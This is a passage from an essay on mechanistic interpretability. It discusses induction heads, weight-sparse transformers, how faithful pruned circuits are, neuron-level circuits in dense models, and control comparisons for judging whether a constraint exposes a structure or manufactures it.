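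In all four sizes, strong previous-token attention tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion of the roughly 300 billion training tokens. A single curve based on training step alone explained 95 per cent of the variance in each network's highest score. Larger models developed such heads somewhat earlier and reached higher scores. The heads' positions varied considerably more than their timing, especially between sizes.

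This is good evidence that standard networks of one family reliably learn to attend to the previous token at about the same time. It's weaker evidence for a shared circuit, because Trott measured where heads attend, not what they do with the information. The networks also had the same training data and similar architectures, so the agreement might not extend to networks with an architectural constraint.

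*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found a similar result when studying how Pythia models work out the meaning of ambiguous words. Different seeds of the 14-million-parameter model improved in much the same way during training, but the layer containing the most important heads varied markedly. The loose matches that Bali and colleagues found between middle-layer heads are consistent with this. Even a broad pattern can be missing from some standard networks. Patrawala and colleagues found a partial reversal between layers in some model families but not others.

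Networks with different architectures share a general strategy for modular addition but can differ in the details. The conjecture is therefore most credible for functions and training times, and much less credible for positions or exact implementations. A researcher who extrapolates from a constrained network needs to say which kind of correspondence the conclusion requires.

### How an induction head works

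The induction head is the most successful case of a mechanism that researchers found in constrained networks and then looked for in standard ones. Suppose each word in "When Marta Olsen arrived Marta" is one token. In Elhage and colleagues' two-layer transformers, a first-layer head records at "Olsen" that the token before it was "Marta". A second-layer head at the second "Marta" then uses this record to find "Olsen" and raise its score as the next token.

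The algebra shows why this takes two layers. Leaving out rescaling and position, let $x_i$ be the vector of the token at position $i$. In the first layer, the score that a head at position $i$ gives position $j$ is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are its query and key matrices. This depends only on the tokens at $i$ and $j$, so the head can't tell what came before $j$. Once a first-layer head has added $Px_{j-1}$ to the stream at $j$, a second-layer head's score also contains the term

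$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K P x_{j-1}.$$

This term compares the current token with the one before $j$. Training can make it large when the two are the same.

Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 can produce the same behaviour through a different, "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism. In the example, an earlier head at the second "Marta" finds the first one and copies its position, 2. The induction head adds one to that position and attends to position 3, "Olsen". GPT-2 can do this because, unlike Olsson and colleagues' own models, it adds information about position to the residual stream.

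### Loosening the limit with smeared keys

A one-layer transformer can't form an induction head because its keys contain no information about the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues removed this limit by "smearing" the keys, which means blending each key with the one before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number each head learns during training, and the sigmoid $\sigma(\alpha)$ keeps the blending weight between 0 and 1. The first token's key stays the same.

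Suppose that $\sigma(\alpha) = 0.2$ and that the query at the second "Marta" scores 1 against the ordinary key of "Marta" and 0 against the keys of the other words. With smeared keys, its scores at the five positions are 0, 0.2, 0.8, 0 and 0.2. The highest score is at "Olsen", because its key is now mostly that of "Marta". A single head can therefore do the matching that previously took two.

The three versions produce the same prediction by different routes:

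| Version | What happens before the match | What the induction head matches |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer transformer | At "Olsen", an earlier head records the preceding token | The current token with the recorded token |
| GPT-2 | At the second "Marta", an earlier head copies the first one's position | That position, moved forward by one |
| Smeared keys | The architecture blends neighbouring keys | The current token with the blended key |

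Olsson and colleagues used the smeared keys to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In ordinary models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the units of the loss) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and one-layer models showed neither change.

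If induction heads were the main cause of the rise in in-context learning, smeared keys should produce the rise in one-layer models and might make it happen earlier in deeper ones. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, some of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. With smeared keys, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier.

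This is stronger evidence than the matching timing alone, because Olsson and colleagues changed what an induction head needs to form, and in-context learning changed with it. The intervention is still somewhat fat-handed, since smeared keys would help any mechanism that uses the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues present smeared-key results only for one- and two-layer models, and they rate this line of evidence as weak for large models.

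### From two layers to forty

Elhage and colleagues could read the two-layer circuit from its weights, but nobody could do this for a large model with MLP blocks. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour. They gave a model a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again. A head counted as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current token the first time and raised that token's score. Because the sequence was random, a head was unlikely to pass the test by relying on familiar phrases.

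All the models with more than one layer had such heads, including a standard model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. This evidence from the standard models themselves justified extending the finding from constrained networks to standard ones. Researchers used the two-layer network to form the hypothesis and learn what to measure, which is the role that LaFollette and Shanks accept for animals.

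The procedure also resembles comparative process tracing and offers a way out of the extrapolator's circle. Olsson and colleagues couldn't trace the whole circuit in a large model, but they could check where its heads attended and how that changed the output. However, these late steps reveal little about the earlier one, because the ordinary and pointer-arithmetic versions both attend to "Olsen" and promote it. They therefore don't meet Steel's condition that an important earlier difference should show up later.

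Comparing the architectures would have helped, because the alternative route in GPT-2 depends on how the model handles position. Researchers could distinguish the two routes by ablating the earlier head's output at one position at a time. Ablating it at "Olsen" should break the ordinary route, and ablating it at the second "Marta" should break the pointer-arithmetic route. The same reasoning applies to other constrained networks, including the weight-sparse transformers that some researchers have proposed as model organisms.

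The evidence was weaker for the larger claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in standard models. Ablating the heads in small attention-only models removed almost all in-context learning, but Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their full-scale models. They also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each full-scale model's training, compared with 200 for the small ones, which made it harder to tell whether two changes coincided. They trained each model only once, and models trained on the same dataset saw the text in the same order. Small models trained on a second dataset showed the same abrupt change, so the order of the text is less likely to have caused it.

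Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model could do more than copy. One helped with translation between English, French and German. On text that followed made-up templates, another gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier examples of the correct template. These heads show that induction can support more abstract kinds of learning, but they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

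For the rest of their case, Olsson and colleagues extrapolated from small models to large ones, which they call an argument by analogy. Its strongest support is that models of very different sizes showed the same abrupt rise in in-context learning at about the same point in training, with no sign of another mechanism taking over in the larger ones. But they acknowledge that larger models have room for other combinations of heads, which might form at the same time and account for more of the in-context learning than induction heads do.

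Later research supports the existence of induction heads much more strongly than the claim about their importance. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) described the evidence for the heads as robust but said relatively little was known about their diversity and how they emerge. Trott regards them as promising candidates for a general mechanism, because heads with this function appear in models of various sizes and develop in similar ways, but notes a continuing debate about how directly they contribute to in-context learning.

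Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt (2025), whom Trott cites on this debate, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates. Their ablations suggested that learning a task from a few examples depends mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Learning from examples is narrower than the overall fall in loss that Olsson and colleagues measured, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training. This fits a caution from Olsson and colleagues in 2022 that the evidence for induction heads was stronger for the point when in-context learning first appears than for the end of training.

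## Weight-sparse transformers and what carries over to dense ones

Olsson and colleagues could look for induction heads in large models because their definition required checking only where a head attends and which token it promotes. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI describe circuits in much finer detail, down to single neurons and weights, so a counterpart in a standard network is harder to recognise. They get this detail by forcing most of a transformer's weights to zero during training. Standard transformers are dense, meaning that nearly all their weights are nonzero.

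Using these circuits to explain dense networks requires three assumptions, each of which could be true without the next: that sparse networks have small circuits, that the circuits researchers extract are the ones the sparse networks use, and that dense networks work the same way.

### Training with few weights

The networks are similar in design to GPT-2 and are trained on Python code. After every training step, Gao and colleagues keep the entries with the largest magnitude in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They keep the same fraction of entries in every matrix. Training starts with dense matrices, and the fraction usually falls steadily over the first half of training to its target, about 1 in 1000 in the sparsest models. The optimiser still calculates updates for zeroed weights, so a weight can return if its update is large enough to put it among the entries kept.

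With so few weights, each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream. Spreading one concept over many channels or neurons uses up connections that the network needs elsewhere, so training favors representing each concept with only a few of them.

Besides making the weights sparse, Gao and colleagues allow only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero, and they use small attention heads. They also add a dense table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to store how often one token follows another. The resulting circuits therefore come from several restrictions and additions, mainly the sparse weights.

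Sparse models need 100 to 1000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. How much researchers can learn about those models from sparse circuits depends on how much of what they find carries over.

### Extracting a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the network must choose between two next tokens. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to them in different ways.

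For each task, they search for the smallest set of nodes that can do the job with everything else switched off. Every node $i$ has an adjustable number $\tau_i$, and its activation $x_i$ becomes

$$\tilde{x}_i = \bar{x}_i + H(\tau_i)\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i),$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average activation over the pretraining data and $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. A node with a positive $\tau_i$ works normally, and any other node is stuck at its average. The search leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts the $\tau_i$ to reduce the loss on the task plus a penalty for each node it keeps. Since $H$ is flat everywhere except at its jump, it gives the optimiser no direction to move in, so the search uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place.

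The usual target is a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86 per cent. Gao and colleagues run the search 256 times with different settings for each model and task pair. They also rescale and shift the pruned network's final scores, but say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

In a comparison of a sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges, averaged over the tasks. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks, because ablating only their nodes and leaving the rest of the network intact severely reduced performance.

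### Closing a quotation

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow by hand:

1. At the opening quotation mark, two neurons in the first MLP block respond. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that there is a quotation mark at all. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value.
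3. At the last token, the head's query is always about the same positive number. The head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which decides the closing mark.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the opening mark gets an attention score of 5 and the other 19 tokens get 0. The opening mark then receives $e^5/(e^5+19)$, or about 89 per cent, of the attention. Suppose also that its value is 1 for a double mark and $-1$ for a single one, and that the other tokens have a value of 0. The head then outputs about 0.89 for a double mark and $-0.89$ for a single one.

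Gao and colleagues checked the claim about the query in the full network. Replacing the query with a constant on all the pretraining data raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. The task uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the main parts of the circuit to the rest of the network. Some of the circuit's nodes keep exactly the same meaning across the pretraining data, but others also respond to different things.

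### Counting brackets

A second circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, which a head in layer 2 combines into a signal for "open bracket". This head spreads its attention almost evenly, so its output is the average of that signal over the whole context, and a more deeply nested list gives a larger average. A head in layer 4 then promotes the double bracket only if the average exceeds a threshold.

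An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose a nested list has two opening brackets among 10 tokens, for an average of 0.2, and a flat list of the same length has one, for an average of 0.1. A threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens with no new opening brackets, its average drops to 0.1 and the threshold classifies it as flat.

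Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the unpruned network, which closed long nested lists with a single bracket. The errors varied with the strength of the channel that carries the average. The researchers could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list.

The simplest form of the bracket circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the researchers reached it partly by hand. A layer 3 attention block largely repeats the layer 2 calculation, so they removed it and rescaled the rest to compensate. They tested this on the channel that both layers write to. Replacing layer 3's contribution with a prediction from layer 2's raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, while removing it raised the loss by 0.004, so most of layer 3's contribution was redundant. The channels they kept have 283 edges to the rest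 of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could find this circuit without examples of the task.

### Do sparse networks have small circuits?

The 16-fold difference is in the number of edges, which the constraint reduces. If 10 nodes feed into 10 others, a dense network has 100 edges between them, while a sparse network may have only a handful. A sparse circuit can therefore have far fewer edges even if it needs as many nodes.

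In a February 2026 replication, Jacob Drori counted nodes instead. Drori trained sparse and dense transformers on simple stories and extracted circuits for three tasks: matching "he" or "she" to a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the question task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the margin was smaller. These results mostly support Gao and colleagues and suggest that sparse training reduces the number of nodes in a circuit as well as the connections between them.

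Removing weights after training doesn't have the same effect. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from vision transformers that classify images, then trained them further to recover accuracy. Zhang then used learned masks to find the nodes behind each network's decisions about 100 kinds of object.

Circuits in the network with 70 per cent of its weights removed contained about 3 times fewer weights than those in the original, and circuits in the network with 90 per cent removed contained about 9 times fewer. These reductions are roughly what one would expect if the circuits had otherwise not changed. The circuits contained slightly more nodes, 15.6 to 15.9 per cent of the network's total compared with 15.0 per cent in the original. They also overlapped with one another at least as much as before.

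Zhang separated the effect of pruning from that of extra training by including a control that most studies of compressed networks lack, a dense network that received the same extra training without losing any weights. In a comparison of three models, the extra training alone enlarged the circuits by 0.24 percentage points, and removing 70 per cent of the weights added another 0.58.

Having few weights is therefore not enough to produce small circuits. Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights can organise a computation around sparsity, whereas pruning after training only removes weights from a computation that formed without it. If so, the constraint on training causes the small circuits, as the intervention reading holds. But Zhang's networks process images and keep a much larger share of their weights than the sparsest language models, so the two studies differ in more than when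 sparsity was imposed. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would be a better test, as Zhang notes.

The size of a weight is also an unreliable guide to its importance in a trained dense network. Turner and colleagues reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that helpful and harmful virtual weights occurred at every magnitude in their one-layer model. Keeping only the largest weights can work during training, when the network has time to adapt to each cut, but it is probably a bad way to find circuits in a network trained without such cuts.

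### Is the extracted circuit the one the network uses?

The search chooses from thousands of nodes and accepts any set that does well once everything else is frozen. Researchers had already found that learned masks can perform well on image tasks even in networks with random weights, which contain no learned mechanism. Drori tested whether something similar happens in weight-sparse transformers and found four reasons for concern.

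In the most striking test, Drori changed the pronoun task into a nonsense task, where the target word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A competent language model would not continue the sentences this way, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the target word a probability of over 95 per cent. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still a very small circuit for something the network doesn't do.

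Pruning can also leave out an important step. In the full network, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the extracted pronoun circuit, the same head attends to every token equally, because the search kept none of its query or key nodes. The circuit still works because the value channels it kept respond strongly to names and barely to anything else. Someone who looked only at the circuit would miss that the full network uses attention to find the name.

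Pruning can also change what a node represents. One node responded negatively to female names in the pruned network and positively to male names in the full one. Another node's activation at the end of a sentence distinguished questions from statements only after pruning, so the node couldn't have played the same role in the full network as it did in the circuit.

The last test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the network should complete with "him". During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. These rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender. The full network gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89 per cent for opposite genders and 81 per cent for the same gender, so it can't have been relying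 mainly on the second rule. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starting points. Of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss, many gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched, which means they used a rule that the network doesn't follow.

The final rescaling causes part of the problem. It can offset pruning, as it can offset the ablation of a head, so a few nodes that each contribute a little can look sufficient. When Drori held the rescaling at its values in the full network, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better to same-gender sentences in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so holding the rescaling fixed doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhang limited the same effect and found that it also mattered when comparing networks. Without the limit, circuits in the dense and moderately pruned networks lost much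 more accuracy than those in the most heavily pruned ones, which could make heavy pruning appear to simplify a network.

These results are a serious problem for the search but do not settle whether Gao and colleagues' own circuits are wrong. Drori set unwanted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori later suspected that using averages would have been more faithful but would have required around 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues also spent about a day on each of three circuits, checking their descriptions by changing individual activations. The long-list failure is especially good evidence for the bracket circuit, which predicted it before it was confirmed in the unpruned network. A circuit unrelated to the network's real method would have been unlikely to predict it.

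The other 17 tasks did not receive this treatment, so the 16-fold figure, an average over all 20, depends mostly on automatic pruning. It reflects the size of the smallest circuit that can do each task, which may be smaller than the one the network uses. Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits fall short of a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. It requires that a supposedly irrelevant node can take its value from any other input without affecting the result, and that two activations with supposedly the same meaning can replace each other. In their early experiments, even the first requirement was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation standard.

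### Making the search harder to fool

Researchers who break weight matrices into simpler components have met the same problem and propose changing the ablation method. When a search switches off everything outside the circuit at once, it can leave out nodes whose effects cancel. For instance, one omitted node might add 4 points to the correct answer and another might subtract 4. Removing both changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Experiments by Ahmad and colleagues suggest that such opposing components are common in language models.

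If researchers instead remove a random selection of the outside nodes, they will often remove one of the pair without the other, and the score will move by 4 points. An adversarial version searches for the most damaging selection, so it would remove only the helpful node. A circuit that passes either test depends much less on cancellations. The adversarial search needs limits, because if it could choose a different selection for every input, it could exploit random noise and break a correct circuit too. One solution is to use a single selection for a whole batch of inputs.

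Drori aims the criticism at the pruning method and says the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training itself is promising. A test that uses no learned masks helps assess that.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, provide one by studying single weights in MLP blocks. They set a weight to zero, find the places in a large body of text where the predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule that describes those places. Let $L_0$ be the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight active only where rule $f$ holds. The rule's recovery is

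$$R(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0},$$

and its score is the smaller of $R(f)$ and $1 - R(\text{not } f)$. A good rule covers the places where the weight matters and leaves out the places where it doesn't. If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, keeping it only where the rule holds gives 2.001 and keeping it only elsewhere gives 2.008, then the two recoveries are 0.9 and 0.2. The score is 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. A rule that applies to more than half of all positions doesn't count.

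In a network from Gao and colleagues, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights had a rule that held reliably when tested on new text. The figure was 9.6 per cent in a sparse network from Drori, 1.5 per cent in Drori's dense network with the same architecture, and 0.4 per cent in a small dense model from the Pythia family. This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe. Still, at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in each network had no reliable rule, and the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

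The comparison may also exaggerate how much the computations themselves differ. Few single weights in the dense models had a large effect, and small effects are harder to measure reliably. A dense network could have clear mechanisms made of many weights acting together, and this test would miss them.

### Bridges between a sparse and a dense network

Even a perfectly faithful sparse circuit would describe only the sparse network. To connect it with a dense one, Gao and colleagues train a new sparse network alongside a finished dense network. Before every attention and MLP block, they add a bridge, which consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder $f_i$ maps the dense network's activations $h_i^{d}$ at location $i$ to activations for the sparse network, and the decoder $g_i$ maps the sparse network's activations $h_i^{s}$ to activations for the dense network. The decoder is linear, and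 the encoder is linear apart from a final step that keeps only the largest values.

Besides the usual prediction loss, training uses three others. The first asks the translations to be accurate:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NMSE}} = \sum_i \Big[\text{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^{d}), h_i^{s}\big) + \text{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^{s}), h_i^{d}\big)\Big],$$

where NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target. The other two involve hybrid networks. Let $y^{d}$ be the dense network's prediction, $y_i^{d\to s}$ the prediction from starting in the dense network and switching to the sparse one at location $i$, and $y_i^{s\to d}$ the prediction from switching the other way. Training then reduces

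$$\sum_i \text{KL}\big(y^{d}, y_i^{d\to s}\big) + \sum_i \text{KL}\big(y^{d}, y_i^{s\to d}\big),$$

where KL measures how far two predictions differ. Both kinds of hybrid therefore have to behave like the dense network. Each changes over only once, since there are far too many ways of mixing the layers to train on them all.

A bridged sparse network is much closer to a measuring instrument than one trained alone. Its training depends on the activations of a particular dense network, so a different dense network would give a different reading. The bridges also require the two networks to agree at every block, which is stricter than requiring them to agree only on the final answer. They can still work differently within a block.

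Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by steering, that is, changing an activation to see whether the behaviour changes as expected. They used a four-layer dense model and two sparse models bridged to it. For the quotation task, they picked a channel just before the last attention block of a sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. For a prompt with a double-quoted string, they calculated how the channel would differ if the string were single-quoted, and used the bridge to turn that difference into a change to the dense model's activations. As they applied more of the change, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

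The second test used a task in which a colon should follow `while True` and a new line should follow `return True`. One sparse channel was strongly negative throughout lines that begin with words such as "if" and "while". Moving this channel towards its `while True` value made the dense model more likely to add a colon after `return True`, though the effect was weaker than in the first test.

Both results suggest that the dense model has a direction for the property in question and that its later layers use that direction. The tests don't show that the dense model computes the property in the same way as the sparse one. It may already have computed the type of quotation mark by the last attention block, and it could have done so with many overlapping neurons where the sparse circuit uses two. Gao and colleagues chose both channels by hand and call the work preliminary.

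Researchers could also find such a direction without a sparse network, by subtracting the dense model's average activations on double-quoted strings from its averages on single-quoted ones. They could then add the difference to the model's activations on a new input. If this steered the model just as well, the bridge would have added little on that task. A bridge would be more valuable for finding features that nobody had thought to look for.

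### Shared behaviour

Sparse and dense models behaved alike in two other results. Dense models of similar ability also fail to close long nested lists properly, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the failure isn't specific to sparse networks. Tokens that are hard for a sparse model to predict also tend to be hard for a dense one, and the correlation is about as strong as between dense models trained from different seeds.

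A dense model's failure on long lists is weak evidence that it shares the sparse network's mechanism, because different mechanisms often produce the same behaviour. Long lists might defeat a dense model that averages brackets, but also one that tracks them in some other way and has seldom seen such long lists in training. As a made-up example, suppose a dense model has a 95 per cent chance of failing if it shares the sparse network's mechanism and a 60 per cent chance if it doesn't. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after seeing the model fail, put the chance of a shared mechanism at $0.95/(0.95 + 0.60)$, or about 61 per cent. The evidence can be strong only if dense models with other mechanisms would usually avoid the error.

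The averaging circuit implies more specific predictions that could be tested on dense models. Adding unrelated text without brackets before a short nested list should cause the same error as making the list longer, because both lower the average. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should cause the opposite error. A dense model that made all these errors, to about the degree expected from the average, would be much better evidence for a shared mechanism.

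Agreement on which tokens are hard is weaker evidence still. An arbitrary variable name is difficult for any model to predict the first time it appears, and a closing bracket is often easy, so much of the correlation comes from the text itself. Clock and pizza networks matched even more closely, agreeing on every held-out addition problem, yet their scores depended on the inputs in different ways. The correlation does show that sparse training hasn't greatly changed which tokens are difficult for the network. Gao and colleagues use it to support the conjecture that sparse and dense networks share small patterns of computation. It gives some support, but it doesn't identify any shared pattern.

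Gao and colleagues' circuit for tracking a variable's type has a more promising connection to standard networks. One head copies the variable's name to the token that holds its value, and a later head uses the name to find that token again. This resembles the two-step arrangement behind an induction head, so the two might be related, although the researchers describe their circuit as only partly interpretable.

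### Circuits in the neurons of dense models

Researchers train sparse networks on the assumption that dense ones are too tangled to interpret directly. Arora and colleagues challenge this assumption with Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense language model from Meta. Their main test is subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents".

They rank neurons by an estimate of how much each contributes to the correct verb's lead over the wrong one, keep the highest-ranked neurons as the circuit, and ablate the rest by setting them to their averages. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's lead that it preserves, after subtracting from both the lead that remains when every neuron is ablated. For example, if the lead is 5 in the full model, 4.6 in the circuit and 1 with every neuron ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is $(4.6-1)/(5-1) = 0.9$. A circuit of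 about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of the lead.

Much of this improvement came from measuring the neurons directly. Earlier studies had mostly used the output of the MLP block, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller, as one would expect, since neurons have preferred axes, unlike the block's output.

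The same point complicates the 16-fold comparison. Gao and colleagues count channels of the residual stream as nodes, along with neurons. In a sparse network the axes of those channels matter, because rotating them would turn a few nonzero weights into many. In a dense network the axes may be close to arbitrary, so a circuit has to include many channels to capture a single direction. Some of the difference in circuit size could therefore come from describing the dense network in unsuitable coordinates. As Zhang mentions, other researchers have rewritten the weights of trained language models as products of sparse matrices and found smaller circuits in the new units, which also suggests that the choice of units matters.

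Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" From 257 neurons with a large estimated effect, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. On most of their 50 questions, changing a single neuron in the capital-naming group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. Changing the group for the general idea of a state had no effect on the top answer.

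These circuits are sparse in neurons but not in connections. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to preserve over 80 per cent of the model's lead on the agreement task, whereas the quotation circuit has 9. The figures are not directly comparable, because each of their edges summarises one neuron's influence on another, including influence through the attention heads, while an edge in a sparse network is a single weight. But they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their small circuits also leave all the attention heads running, so they explain less of the computation than the quotation circuit does.

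Sparse training still produces circuits that are easier to follow from beginning to end. But the neuron results weaken the case that it is the only way to get localised mechanisms, and they make it easier to check sparse circuits against dense networks. In the dense model from the steering experiment, researchers could look for an early neuron that responds to both kinds of quotation mark, another that distinguishes them, and a head that uses the first to find the mark and the second to copy its type. If they instead found the type signal spread over dozens of neurons, the sparse circuit would match the dense network in the information it uses but not in how it computes that information.

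## Control comparisons that separate exposure from manufacture

Finding the parts of Gao and colleagues' quotation circuit in a dense network would be good evidence that sparse training had exposed the circuit rather than manufactured it. Finding them in a second sparse network would add almost no evidence, because one would expect them there either way.

### Why the constrained network settles little

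Let $E$ be the hypothesis that a constraint exposed some structure, $M$ the hypothesis that it manufactured the structure, and $r$ the result of a test. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(E\mid r)}{P(M\mid r)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(M)}\times\frac{P(r\mid E)}{P(r\mid M)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the result leaves the odds where they were.

Suppose someone gives exposure and manufacture a probability of 0.5 each, then finds the structure in the constrained network. If the chance of finding it was 0.9 under both hypotheses, the probability of exposure stays at 0.5. Now suppose a test on standard networks would succeed with probability 0.8 under exposure and 0.2 under manufacture. A success raises the probability of exposure to 0.8, and a failure lowers it to 0.2.

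Studying the constrained network more thoroughly can't show whether the constraint exposed the mechanism or manufactured it. New seeds, clear diagrams and successful ablations all show that the mechanism is real in that network, but it would be real there in either case.

Starting from even odds, two successes with a likelihood ratio of 4 each would give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94 per cent. But one can multiply the ratios only if the tests don't share a source of error. If both rely on the same faulty method of detecting the structure, the second success may add very little evidence. Some controls also can't separate exposure from selection.

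### Matched twins

The most direct control is a group of unconstrained networks that are otherwise trained the same way as the constrained ones. Researchers use the same method to search both groups for the structure. Nearly all the unconstrained networks should have it if the constraint exposes the structure, and almost none should if the constraint manufactures it. An intermediate share suggests selection.

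This takes more runs than most studies have. If none of 10 twins contains the structure, up to 26 per cent of standard networks could still have it (at 95 per cent confidence), because a structure with that frequency would be missing from all 10 about one time in 20. With 30 twins, the limit falls to about 10 per cent. Testing one twin on more text doesn't lower the limit, because it measures that network more precisely without measuring how networks vary.

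The networks should also have about the same loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that more weight sparsity usually makes circuits smaller and easier to interpret but worsens performance. A dense counterpart with a lower loss may therefore have a larger circuit partly because it does the task better.

Researchers can equalise the loss by stopping the unconstrained twins early, making them smaller or making the constrained networks larger. Each method changes something besides the constraint, so it is best to use at least two, along with a comparison after equal training. A difference that appears in all the comparisons is unlikely to come from the matching method.

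The main danger is a false negative, because a search that works on a few sparse weights may miss the same mechanism when a dense network spreads it over many directions.

### Sham constraints

Comparing matched twins can show that a constraint changed the structure, but not which part of the constraint was responsible. To find that out, researchers need a sham constraint, which acts as a placebo by reducing capacity as much as the real one while having no interpretable content.

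A sham control for weight sparsity could force random groups of weights to share a value, leaving as many free values as the sparse network has nonzero weights. The network would lose flexibility but keep all its connections. For Kerce's per-layer supervision, the extra losses could use a fixed random relabelling of the vocabulary. Each layer would still have to predict the next token, but in a form that the normal output matrix could not decode.

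The results make sense only alongside those from the twins:

| Structure in standard twins | Structure under the sham | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | The content of the real constraint manufactured it |
| Absent | Present | The loss of capacity manufactured it |
| Present | Present | Networks learn it under many conditions, so the real constraint probably exposed it |
| Present | Absent | Standard networks learn it, but the sham prevents it |

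A sham constraint can mislead if it is harsher than the real one, so researchers should adjust it until the losses match. It can also mislead if it contains some of the content it is supposed to lack.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a measuring instrument, the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder of this kind learns which activations switch each unit on and which direction the unit adds to the reconstruction. They trained versions with one of these fixed at its random starting values, and a "soft-frozen" version in which each unit's direction had to stay close to its random start. If the usual scores measure how well an autoencoder has found the network's features, these versions should score much worse than an ordinary one.

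On activations from language models, the random baselines did nearly as well as fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for readability, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out known concepts with a few units, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour. The gap was somewhat larger for reconstruction, at 0.79 against 0.85.

The soft-frozen version is an imperfect control, though, because it lets a direction move up to about 37 degrees from its start. After moving that far, it can have a component of 0.6 along a direction learned in training, far more than two random directions usually share in a space with thousands of dimensions. Good scores for this version show that an autoencoder needs little movement to do well, but they don't show that it needs no learned directions. The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and their readability scores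 also stayed high.

Researchers can also keep the constraint and change the task, as Yildirim did with $S_5$ to check whether the spherical constraint simply made training easier.

### Varying the strength

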